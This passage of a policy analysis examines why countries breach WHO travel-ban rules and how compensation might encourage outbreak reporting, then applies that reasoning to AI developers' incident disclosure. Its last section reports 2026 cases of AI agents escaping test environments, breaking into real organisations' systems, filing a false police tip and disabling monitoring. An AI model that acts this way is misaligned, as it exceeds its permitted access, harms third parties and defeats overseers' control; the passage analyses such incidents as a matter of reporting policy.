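The case that foreign bans delay laboratory samples is even weaker. The best-documented delay of 2026, when samples from Ituri took too long to reach Kinshasa, happened inside the DRC before any foreign ban existed. Bans could plausibly cause delays, since samples need cold storage and often travel on passenger aircraft.

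Critics also argue that bans push travellers towards informal crossings, where nobody checks their health or records their names. This is plausible in Central and West Africa, where many people already cross borders informally, but no study seems to have counted people at these crossings before and after a ban, as a convincing test would. Evidence that Ebola spread mainly by land does not show that bans on air travel caused people to cross by land. The changing routes of Delta and Omicron do not show that bans diverted people to informal crossings either, because infected travellers could have used ordinary airports.

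### Did WHO's advice go beyond the evidence?

According to Eaton and Humphreys, WHO advised against COVID-19 travel restrictions on 30 January 2020 because the evidence suggested that restrictions may slow a disease but do not prevent it, and they harm the economy and people's wellbeing. Seif Al-Abri, who directed disease surveillance at Oman's health ministry, passed this advice on to a government committee four days later. Half an hour after he left the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China.

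WHO was right that travel restrictions would not stop the pandemic, but its general advice against them was more confident than the evidence allowed. A ban that only slows a disease may still do more good than harm, depending on what the government can do with the extra time. WHO had little evidence on whether a ban would slow a new coronavirus or whether the delay would outweigh the harm, and governments that closed their borders had no better evidence that closure would help. Yang and colleagues note that most earlier studies were simulations and that governments had not used travel controls widely in previous pandemics.

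In May 2021, the health policy researcher Karen Grépin said that travel measures had "without a doubt" been effective in various contexts, but warned that blanket measures for all countries would achieve little (Santos, 2021, *Travel Restrictions & Other Cross-Border Pandemic Control Measures Need More Coordination*). That July, WHO began to recommend measures that fit each country's risk and circumstances. According to *WHO's pandemic response recommendations after COVID-19* (2025), WHO now expects states to have laws that let them screen, test and quarantine international travellers.

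WHO's advice against Ebola bans has much better support, at least for distant countries with good hospitals, because the 2014 restrictions reduced a risk that was already tiny. WHO's *Implementation of border health and international travel-related temporary recommendations* (2026) tells countries that share no land border with an affected area to train border staff, plan for sick arrivals and trace the contacts of any case.

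Kamradt-Scott, a specialist in international security, doubted in 2014 that such evidence would be enough. In comments on Bogoch's study published by the Science Media Centre, he agreed that exit screening was a far better use of limited resources, but said that leaders were under immense political pressure to be seen doing all they could to protect their citizens. A ban lets leaders show they are acting as soon as they announce it, even if the disease has already arrived.

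## Why do the breaches go unpunished, and what could protect countries that report?

A government that closes its border against WHO's advice can win credit at home and risks very little abroad. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot give it orders. Countries shut out this way have almost never taken formal action.

### What can WHO or an affected country do?

WHO can't question a measure it doesn't know about. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 7 February 2020 almost half of all states had imposed a COVID-19 border restriction that went beyond WHO's advice. WHO said at the time that two-thirds of countries had not officially notified it of their measures. The failure to notify is probably the most clear-cut breach of Article 43 on record, because a government that misses the 48-hour deadline has broken the rule however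 good its scientific reasons are.

It is much harder to say which governments broke the rest of the article, because WHO passes the explanations it receives to other governments but does not publish them. Worsnop and colleagues therefore write only that a restriction was inconsistent with WHO's advice, and avoid calling it a violation.

WHO could name the governments that ignore its advice, but it did not in the influenza pandemic of 2009 or the Ebola epidemic of 2014. It said that 47 states had imposed excessive measures against Ebola, but an official told Worsnop by email that it had no plans to publish the list. WHO depends on the same governments for money and cooperation, and its position has weakened since those outbreaks. After the United States stopped paying, WHO cut almost 3,000 posts, or 22 percent of its staff, in the first half of 2025, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government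 and the World Health Organization* (2026).

Article 56 of the 2005 IHR provides for mediation and arbitration, so Worsnop slightly overstates the problem in writing that the Regulations no longer contain a way to settle disputes. But arbitration needs the consent of both sides, and a government that expects to lose can refuse. The older Regulations let a state take a complaint to WHO's Director-General. Only Turkey ever did so formally, in 1970, when it accused Bulgaria and Romania of needlessly restricting its goods during a cholera outbreak. A WHO committee resolved the matter.

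Countries could also retaliate, but they rarely do. A government in the middle of an epidemic has little to threaten others with, and it may need aid from the states that have closed their borders. Uganda, for instance, chose diplomacy in 2026 rather than banning Emirates flights. Article 43 does not cover airlines that cancel flights on their own initiative, so stronger enforcement against governments would not bring those flights back.

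### Is the United States still bound?

The United States led the restrictions on Uganda in 2026, and its government denies that the International Health Regulations (IHR) bind it. The IHR took effect there in July 2007, as an executive agreement that did not need the Senate's consent (KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024)). Two later events put that obligation in doubt.

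The first was the US government's rejection of the 2024 amendments, announced on 18 July 2025. This changes little for travel restrictions, because the amendments left the main tests in Article 43 unchanged.

The second was the United States' withdrawal from WHO. The country gave notice on 22 January 2025 and announced a year later that the withdrawal was complete (CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026)). The administration has also said that the IHR no longer bind the country.

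The validity of the withdrawal is disputed. WHO's constitution contains no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues in full for the current fiscal year. According to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026), the United States owed at least US$133 million, had shown no sign of paying, and so had not legally left.

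WHO has some precedent for refusing to accept a member's withdrawal. When seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, it treated them as "inactive members" (Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*). EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that in May 2026 the Assembly suspended American voting rights for its 2027 session because of the unpaid dues. This implies that WHO still counts the United States as a member, since a state that had left would have no vote to suspend. KFF, though, describes it as a former member.

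The 2005 International Health Regulations (IHR) still apply to the United States if its withdrawal from WHO is invalid, and they might apply even if it is valid. Liechtenstein and the Holy See are parties to the IHR without belonging to WHO, so membership is not essential. The US health department warned in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would become binding unless rejected, "regardless of the United States' withdrawal". This counts against the claim that leaving WHO ended the obligation, although the withdrawal was not due to take effect for another six months. The United States can reply that WHO's constitution gives the Regulations their force, so a state that leaves the organisation leaves them too.

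The United States is probably still bound by the 2005 text, at least while its dues are unpaid. This makes little practical difference to Uganda, because the American government denies the obligation and no tribunal could hear a complaint without its consent.

### Does declaring an emergency bring on the bans?

When WHO declares a PHEIC, it warns governments about a serious outbreak and usually advises them in the same statement not to close their borders. Some governments seem to respond to the warning by closing their borders anyway.

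Worsnop recorded whether and when each of 194 states imposed a barrier to travel or trade during the West African Ebola epidemic, and found that 44 had done so by January 2015. This is fewer than the 58 that Rhymer and Speare counted, partly because she left out states that only quarantined travellers. Only Gambia and Bahrain acted before WHO declared a PHEIC on 8 August 2014. The other 42 imposed their barriers from the day after the declaration onward, and almost half of the 44 had barriers in place within about two weeks of it.

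The epidemic was well known before August. Médecins Sans Frontières had called it unprecedented on 31 March. In Worsnop's statistical model, with the number of Ebola cases held constant, about 1.3 more countries a day imposed barriers in the two weeks after the declaration than at other times, or about 18 more countries in total. Media coverage also predicted new barriers, though cases and deaths did not, and an increase in those two weeks remained after she adjusted for coverage.

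Worsnop found little sign that fear had led powerful governments to press WHO to declare an emergency and to close their own borders at the same time. Richer countries were no more likely than poorer ones to impose barriers in those two weeks, although African countries were more likely to do so than others. A second, smaller wave of barriers came in the week of 12 October, just after a nurse in Texas caught Ebola from a patient, so WHO's declaration was not the only event that prompted governments to act.

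The COVID-19 study looked for the same pattern. Only 27 states, or 14 percent, had restricted travel beyond WHO's advice before it declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020. About 14 more states imposed their first restriction on the three days after the declaration than on other days. After WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, the difference was about seven. Antigua and Barbuda, Japan and the United States all cited WHO's declaration when they barred travellers from China.

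The effect of the declaration is hard to isolate because so much happened in late January 2020. WHO had issued travel advice on 27 January, and in one version of the analysis, new restrictions were also more common than usual in the three days after that advice, so the rise may have begun before the declaration. Worsnop and colleagues still found a jump when they compared the few days on either side of the declaration. They chose this comparison because WHO could easily have acted a little earlier or later. Its committee had been divided on the question only a week before.

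This is fairly good evidence that a declaration affects when governments close their borders, but weaker evidence that they would have kept them open without one. By the end of March 2020 every state had gone beyond WHO's original advice, so many of those that acted in early February would probably have acted within weeks anyway.

The effect isn't universal either. Few states imposed restrictions over Zika, which WHO declared an emergency in 2016. Worsnop and colleagues suggest that WHO's classification of Omicron as a variant of concern may have prompted bans in 2021, but Britain announced its ban the evening before WHO's experts met. Still, a government deciding whether to report a serious outbreak has to expect that WHO's formal alarm, which helps bring in foreign aid, may also bring restrictions sooner.

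### What can trade law do that health law can't?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* governs what states may do to keep out diseases carried by food, animals and plants. Its tests resemble those in Article 43. A measure must rest on scientific principles and may not restrict trade more than the state's chosen level of protection requires. A state with too little evidence may act provisionally, but must seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

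The two systems differ mainly in enforcement. An exporting country can take a case to a WTO panel without the other side's consent. The panel's ruling becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser keeps its measure, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods.

In one such case, India penalized disclosure by banning poultry from countries that reported avian influenza, including mild strains. The United States complained in March 2012, won before a panel in October 2014, and won again on appeal in June 2015. The two governments did not settle the dispute until 2023.

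The agreement applies to goods and the animals and plants they come from, so it would cover a ban on Peruvian fish today but not a ban on Ugandan travellers. The WTO's agreement on services largely excludes air traffic rights, so it offers little help with cancelled flights. Trade law therefore barely covers most of the losses described in the earlier sections, which came from visitors staying away.

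Even where the agreement does apply, governments may not use it. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, about a quarter of all countries imposed restrictions against WHO's advice, most of them bans on pork from countries with human cases. The virus could not spread through pork, so these bans had almost no scientific support. Most of them targeted the United States, which had one of the highest numbers of cases. On 30 April the State Department instructed American embassies to press for their removal, but Worsnop found no evidence that the United States then punished any country for the bans.

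Exporters raised the bans that June in the WTO committee that oversees the agreement, but no country challenged them before a panel. China did not say until late October that it would reopen its market to American pork. Judging by the Indian case, a panel set up in May could not have ruled by then. Worsnop thinks the American warnings may have deterred some states from imposing bans. If so, the threat of a WTO case may have helped, but a threat from the United States carries more weight than one from Peru.

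A health tribunal on the WTO model would therefore suit long restrictions better than short ones. It might have ruled in time on Britain's Beta restrictions, but not on its much shorter Omicron ban. WTO rulings require the losing government to change its measure, but not to repay what exporters lost while it was in force. The WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments to it, so a losing government could stall a ruling by filing an appeal that the body was unable to hear.

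### Publicity, clearer rules and graded alerts

The cheapest remedy is to publish every restriction and the government's stated reasons for it. Affected countries could then challenge weak reasoning in public, and importers or airlines hurt by a ban could cite it when lobbying their own government. WHO already has the right to ask for this information. If WHO is too worried about its funding to publish, a university or an interested government could keep the register, as Worsnop and colleagues suggest. In 2015, Rhymer and Speare showed that two researchers could find nearly every state's rules in a month.

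Publicity works only if a government minds being on the list. A minister whom WHO accuses of protecting his country too strictly may be happy to repeat the accusation at home. A register could also spread restrictions by showing undecided governments that their neighbours have already imposed them. This last worry is speculative, although Worsnop found some signs that governments followed others in their region during the Ebola epidemic. Publishing the reasons for restrictions would probably do more good than publishing only a list of names, because readers could see at once that a rule such as Canada's three-month limit in 2014 didn't match the disease.

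Clearer criteria would make that comparison easier. The IHR do not specify what makes a government's justification sufficient. WHO could set out in advance which measures it will presume to be lawful. For a disease with a known incubation period, for example, an entry ban might have to stop applying to travellers once they had been out of the affected area for that long, and a government might have to show why quarantine would not be enough. Such criteria would show ministries how to comply and make unlawful restrictions harder to defend.

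Clearer criteria are worth having, mainly because publicity and arbitration would both work better with them, but they are unlikely to change much on their own. The older Regulations stated the maximum measures for cholera quite precisely, yet 33 countries exceeded them during a single outbreak in Asia in 1965. Criteria are also hard to write for new diseases, and governments are most likely to panic when a disease is new. In the talks before 2005, at least some states refused to let WHO's recommendations bind them without exceptions, and they would probably resist a detailed code for the same reason.

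Some reviewers of the Ebola response proposed a third change, an alert below the level of a PHEIC. WHO could then call for help early without declaring a PHEIC, which seems to prompt bans. The United States asked for such a tiered system when states negotiated the 2024 amendments. The states instead adopted a grade above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency, which does not help a country with a smaller outbreak.

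Worsnop doubts that a lower alert would help, because any WHO announcement might provoke some governments, and a full PHEIC would still bring restrictions when coordination matters most. In May 2026, WHO used only the lower of its two grades for Ebola and the American ban followed anyway, which supports her view. But Worsnop also notes that states imposed no such barriers over Middle East respiratory syndrome, which WHO never declared an emergency, so governments may react less strongly to outbreaks without a formal declaration. If so, an early, lower grade could do some good, as long as it brought money and staff and WHO didn't hold a press conference about it.

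### Could sanctions work?

After the Ebola epidemic, one proposal was to examine sanctions against states that restrict travel without justification. Sanctions would address the problem most directly, because they would penalise the government that imposes the ban. For instance, WHO could suspend the state's voting rights, as it does over unpaid dues, or authorise the affected country to retaliate.

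States have shown no wish to give WHO such powers. The 2024 amendments created a committee to help governments carry out the IHR, and KFF describes its role as "non-punitive". A state that dislikes a penalty can also try to leave WHO, as the United States and Argentina have tried to do for other reasons. Retaliation would mostly help large economies. If Uganda had closed its airspace to Emirates, it would have cut one of its own main links to the outside world but only five of Dubai's weekly flights.

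Worsnop suggests reducing what leaders gain from a ban instead. A ban protects a minister politically because he can say he tried to keep the disease out. It would no longer do so if WHO persuaded the public that bans don't work. This might succeed for Ebola in rich countries, where there is good evidence for that message. It is riskier as general advice, because early restrictions gave some countries more time against COVID-19. If WHO said that bans never help, it would sooner or later be wrong, and people would have less reason to believe WHO next time.

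### Paying countries that report

None of these remedies is likely to make bans rare soon, but compensation reduces what a country loses by reporting when they happen. The payment need not cover the whole loss, only enough of it to persuade a country to report. In the invented example given earlier, that was a little over a quarter of the expected loss from restrictions.

The National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025) recommended that development banks and philanthropies set up a mechanism to offset the economic harm of reporting an epidemic quickly. In October 2026, Robert Agyarko and nine co-authors proposed a version of this mechanism in Think Global Health. They compare it with existing schemes that compensate people for losses they bear for the public good, such as farmers whose animals are destroyed to stop a livestock disease.

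One proposal is for a fund or insurance scheme run by governments, development banks and regional organisations. It would make parametric payments, which are fixed sums paid automatically when a specified event occurs, without an assessment of actual losses. The event would be WHO's declaration of a PHEIC or a pandemic emergency. Poorer countries would receive more, and high-income countries would receive nothing. The scheme's proponents argue that money could reach a country within days of its first report.

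The main attraction of a fixed payout triggered by a PHEIC declaration is speed. Most money for outbreaks comes as grants after an appeal, according to PreventionWeb's *Scalable solutions in pandemic and epidemic risk finance*. A fixed sum also avoids an argument that could last years over how much of a lost tourist season was due to a ban and how much to fear of the disease. If PHEIC declarations tend to bring on restrictions, the money would arrive at about the time the losses begin.

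### The World Bank's earlier attempt

From 2017, the World Bank ran a related scheme, the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, meant to get money quickly to poor countries with a major outbreak. Investors bought high-interest bonds and agreed to lose some or all of their capital if an epidemic met certain conditions. Together with similar contracts, the bonds could release up to US$425 million. A separate cash fund could pay for outbreaks that did not meet the conditions.

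The insurance conditions turned out to be too strict. For Ebola, the insurance paid out only if at least 20 people died in a second country. The epidemic that began in the DRC in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but almost all of them died in the DRC, so the insurance paid nothing. The cash fund provided about US$61 million.

COVID-19 did trigger the insurance, but late. The rules required 12 weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak and cases to be growing fast enough. The pandemic met all the conditions on 31 March 2020, two months after WHO declared a PHEIC. The facility then divided about US$196 million among 64 countries, or roughly US$3 million each. The World Bank did not renew the scheme.

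The facility's record is stronger evidence against complicated payout triggers than against compensating countries that report. The facility was supposed to pay for outbreak response and offered no reward for reporting, so its record can't show whether a reward would persuade a government to report. Its payout conditions were complicated because investors wanted protection against paying for small outbreaks. A public fund could use a single trigger if donors were willing to carry the risk themselves.

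### Would the money come in time?

*Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan) describes a trigger as a set of criteria that determines, among other things, when money is released. A PHEIC declaration is a simple trigger, but it doesn't always come soon after the first report.

| Outbreak | First official report or announcement | PHEIC declared | Wait |
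|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Ebola, eastern DRC | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Omicron | 24 November 2021 | No new declaration | No payment |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days |

A scheme like this would have worked well in 2026, when the wait for a declaration was 12 days. It would have been nearly a year late for the 2018 epidemic, because WHO's committee met three times before it agreed that there was an emergency. A fund triggered only by a declaration would have paid South Africa and Botswana nothing for reporting Omicron, since the COVID-19 emergency had already been in force for almost two years. This gap is serious because Agyarko and his co-authors use the Omicron bans as their example of why such a fund is needed. The fund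 would need a separate rule for dangerous new variants.

The more basic problem is that the trigger depends on how bad an outbreak becomes, not on how quickly the government reported it. If a country reports a handful of cases and stops the disease within a month, a PHEIC may never be declared, and the country then gets nothing. A declaration is much more likely if the government stays silent until the disease has crossed three borders. The fund could refuse to pay governments that delayed, but only if it could establish when they first knew about the outbreak.

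A government also has to discount the payment by the chance that it never comes. If officials think that only one report in ten will lead to a PHEIC, the promised sum has to be ten times as large to be worth as much to them as a guaranteed payment. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because the harshest restrictions also tend to fall on the outbreaks that become emergencies.

WHO has no precise formula for declaring a PHEIC, and Worsnop and colleagues cite research that its committees have applied the criteria unevenly and subjectively. That is a weakness in a parametric scheme, which is supposed to pay out on a trigger nobody can dispute. If hundreds of millions of dollars depended on each declaration, affected countries would have a reason to press for one and donors a reason to press for delay.

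### False alarms and small payments

A fund that paid countries as soon as they notified WHO would reward reporting directly, but it would also pay for false alarms. In the earlier example of a country where outbreaks are rare, nearly three in four payments would be for outbreaks that did not exist. Some governments might also report doubtful cases for the money.

Yet a PHEIC trigger can also err the other way, by denying payment to a country that reported early. The plague outbreak that India reported in 1994 was so limited that it would probably never have qualified as an international emergency. Under the proposed scheme, India would have borne the whole loss, although it had given the kind of early warning the scheme is meant to encourage. Two payments would work better than one: a modest sum when WHO judges that a report was prompt and made in good faith, even if it proves mistaken,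 and a larger sum if the outbreak becomes an emergency.

Payments would have to be much larger than those from the World Bank's facility. Its maximum of US$425 million would have covered about 15 percent of West Africa's estimated losses in its Ebola epidemic. In 2020, countries received an average of US$3 million each, which is less than Uganda earns from tourism in a day. A health ministry would welcome that amount, but it would hardly persuade a finance minister who expected to lose a season's tourism income.

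Uniform payments would also undercompensate some of the countries that lose most. Uganda had far more tourists to lose than the eastern DRC, so equal payments would bear little relation to their losses from the bans. It is also unclear whether a fund for countries that report outbreaks would owe anything to South Sudan, whose travelers the United States barred even though the country had no outbreak to report.

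A fund could tie part of its payment to the restrictions. Airline schedules show within days how many seats have disappeared from a country's routes. A payment that grew with the number of lost seats would match the actual penalty more closely than one tied to a PHEIC. It would also cover flights that airlines cancelled on their own. It would work less well where airlines kept flying but governments turned passengers away, as happened between Entebbe and Dubai. The fund would need a reliable public list of entry bans for those cases.

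Livestock compensation schemes pay the farmer, who decides whether to call the vet. An outbreak fund would pay a national government, but a hospital or a mayor may hold back the report before it reaches the government, so some of the money would have to go to them too.

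## What does an AI developer risk by reporting an incident?

An AI developer faces much the same choice as a health ministry. It is often the first to know, and sometimes the only one to know, of an AI incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused serious harm. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and investigations and lawsuits followed.

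The reporting condition from earlier, A + G + qP > R(1 − q), still applies, but some of its terms stand for different things. R is now the loss from departing customers, investigations, lawsuits, and delayed or restricted releases. A is what a report brings in, such as the victim's help in working out what happened. The chance of discovery, q, depends on whether victims notice, employees talk, or journalists and outside researchers find out. P is still the added loss if outsiders expose the concealment.

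The biggest change when the reporter is an AI developer instead of a country is in G, the extra harm that silence does to the party keeping silent. A government suffers when an outbreak spreads at home, but most of the harm from an AI break-in falls on others. Silence therefore harms a developer less than it harms a country, unless the victims can make the developer compensate them. A country rarely causes its outbreak, whereas a developer built the system that did the damage, so part of R is accountability that should, in fairness, remain.

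### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

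In June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

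OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, wrongly told that they had no internet access, broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic came across the relevant records while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the first three.

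The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were milder. One model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). Another submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the company knew | When it reported, and to whom | Did exposure come first? | What followed |
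|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Public, 21 July | The attack was public, but not OpenAI's role | Senate questions, federal subpoena, California lawsuit |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Government agency, 10 September | No | Rebuke from the prime minister, parliamentary hearing, government review |
| Anthropic, three break-ins | From April | 23–24 July | Victims, 27 July; public, 30 July | No | Independent review, federal subpoena |
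| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | Public, September | No | Same review and subpoena |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police, 7 October; public, 9 October | No | Criticism from police, White House demand for reports |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | Late September | State Department, 8 October | No | White House demand for reports |

Some of the dates in the third column are open to challenge. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping, which would mean it could have known before 20 July.

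Meta and Google appear much less in this history. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. None of the incidents in the table was Google's.

### How likely was discovery?

Most victims did not notice the break-ins. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected theirs, and Philadelphia police found the false tip in their spam records only after Anthropic told them about it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). So q seems to have been low for small break-ins. It was probably higher for Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents attacked for more than two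 days.

Outsiders are getting better at finding such incidents. Merken and Scarcella report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that outside researchers have identified further incidents that allegedly involved OpenAI-linked agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed on 4 August that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). A developer that shares its models or records with such bodies raises the chance that outsiders will find its incidents.

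A company can also avoid learning about incidents by not looking for them. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own retrospective review. OpenAI has said its continuing search costs more than US$500,000 a day. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report and, at a low q, would probably have escaped notice. A count of disclosed incidents therefore partly measures how hard each company looked, just as a count of reported outbreaks partly measures how closely each country watches for disease.

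### What happened to the companies afterwards?

On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wanted marketing material and documents on incidents and safeguards, and planned to seek testimony from top executives.

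California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance through unsafe testing. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the number came from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 of those cases were public, according to NBC News as cited by Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

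The suit comes closest in these cases to a penalty for disclosure, because the state is using the company's own account against it. But Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so the company may have been forced to give that account. Hugging Face had also already made the main attack public. A promise to protect voluntary reports might not have covered much of this case.

The fines could be small. California wants US$2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be US$400,000, less than OpenAI spends on its search in a day. But a court might count differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. The state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking a court order that could restrict how the company tests its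 models. No court has ruled on the claims.

OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). South Africa made a similar objection to the travel bans over Omicron, though it had not created the variant.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October over the safety of ChatGPT for consumers (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026)). Those suits concern a product already on sale and should not count as a penalty for reporting the break-ins.

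In Australia, much of the complaint was about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare breach on 24 September and said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken so long to tell the government. Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October and began with an apology (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, which is also the reason health ministries give for waiting on a laboratory result.

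OpenAI then reported faster. Kwon told the hearing that the company had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). This is what one would expect if penalizing delay speeds up reporting, but one fast report after public criticism is weak evidence, and new real-time monitoring also helped.

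Anthropic's October disclosure affected every developer. On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new group of officials overseeing AI, declared that notification of incidents was "not optional". It said it would not tolerate late notification, though Curi and colleagues note that it named no penalty. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the false tip unacceptable (Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*). Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, so slow detection caused most of the delay.

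### Did early disclosers fare worse than late ones?

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after establishing it. Anthropic told the victims of its first three break-ins within about four days of starting its review, and told Philadelphia police after nine days. The Medicare notice took at least 29 days. The fastest report led to the heaviest legal consequences, which might suggest that developers do not benefit from reporting quickly.

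OpenAI reported fastest, but its incident was also by far the worst, so the speed of its report is probably not why California sued it and not Anthropic. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic's first three break-ins came from six test runs. That difference in scale could explain California's choice even if neither company had disclosed anything voluntarily.

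The FTC's subpoenas show that a prompt, voluntary report is not enough to keep investigators away. Anthropic found its July break-ins itself and told the victims before they noticed, but the FTC subpoenaed it along with OpenAI. The FTC may still have treated Anthropic more gently in ways that outsiders cannot see.

A developer that stays out of the news may still be sued. In November the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, demanding a pause in AI development (Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*). If people come to suspect every developer, a company gains less by staying silent, just as a country loses less by reporting an outbreak if others have already imposed travel bans on it.

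Six incidents at two companies can't settle whether disclosing early hurts a developer. The incidents differ in severity, victim and country, and they are not independent, since OpenAI's disclosure set off Anthropic's search. Any incident that a developer successfully hid would also be missing from the list. These cases give no good reason to think that disclosing early made things worse for developers, and events in Australia offer some evidence that delay made things worse for OpenAI. Disclosing an incident at all seems to hurt a developer more than disclosing it early does.

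Lost customers are the least visible part of R, because a business that picks another supplier rarely says why. Anthropic imposed some of the other burdens on itself. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of its July review, and in October it restricted some of its models' internet access during testing (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*). A careful company would take such steps whether or not it told anyone about the incident.

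### What must developers report by law?

No US federal law generally requires a developer to report dangerous behaviour by its models. Merken and Scarcella explain that narrower rules apply in some cases. A publicly traded company, for example, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behaviour caused no data breach or other concrete harm.

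Three other laws apply directly to developers of the most capable models: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the New York deadlines, which apply from 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | A critical safety incident, defined in similar terms |
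| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect confidential information | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law |
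| Maximum penalty for silence | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |

Under the New York act, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)), and California uses the same figures. No break-in in the table came near that threshold. OpenAI's report in October that its internal agents could disable monitoring comes closer to California's rule on deception, but lawyers could still argue over whether that behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

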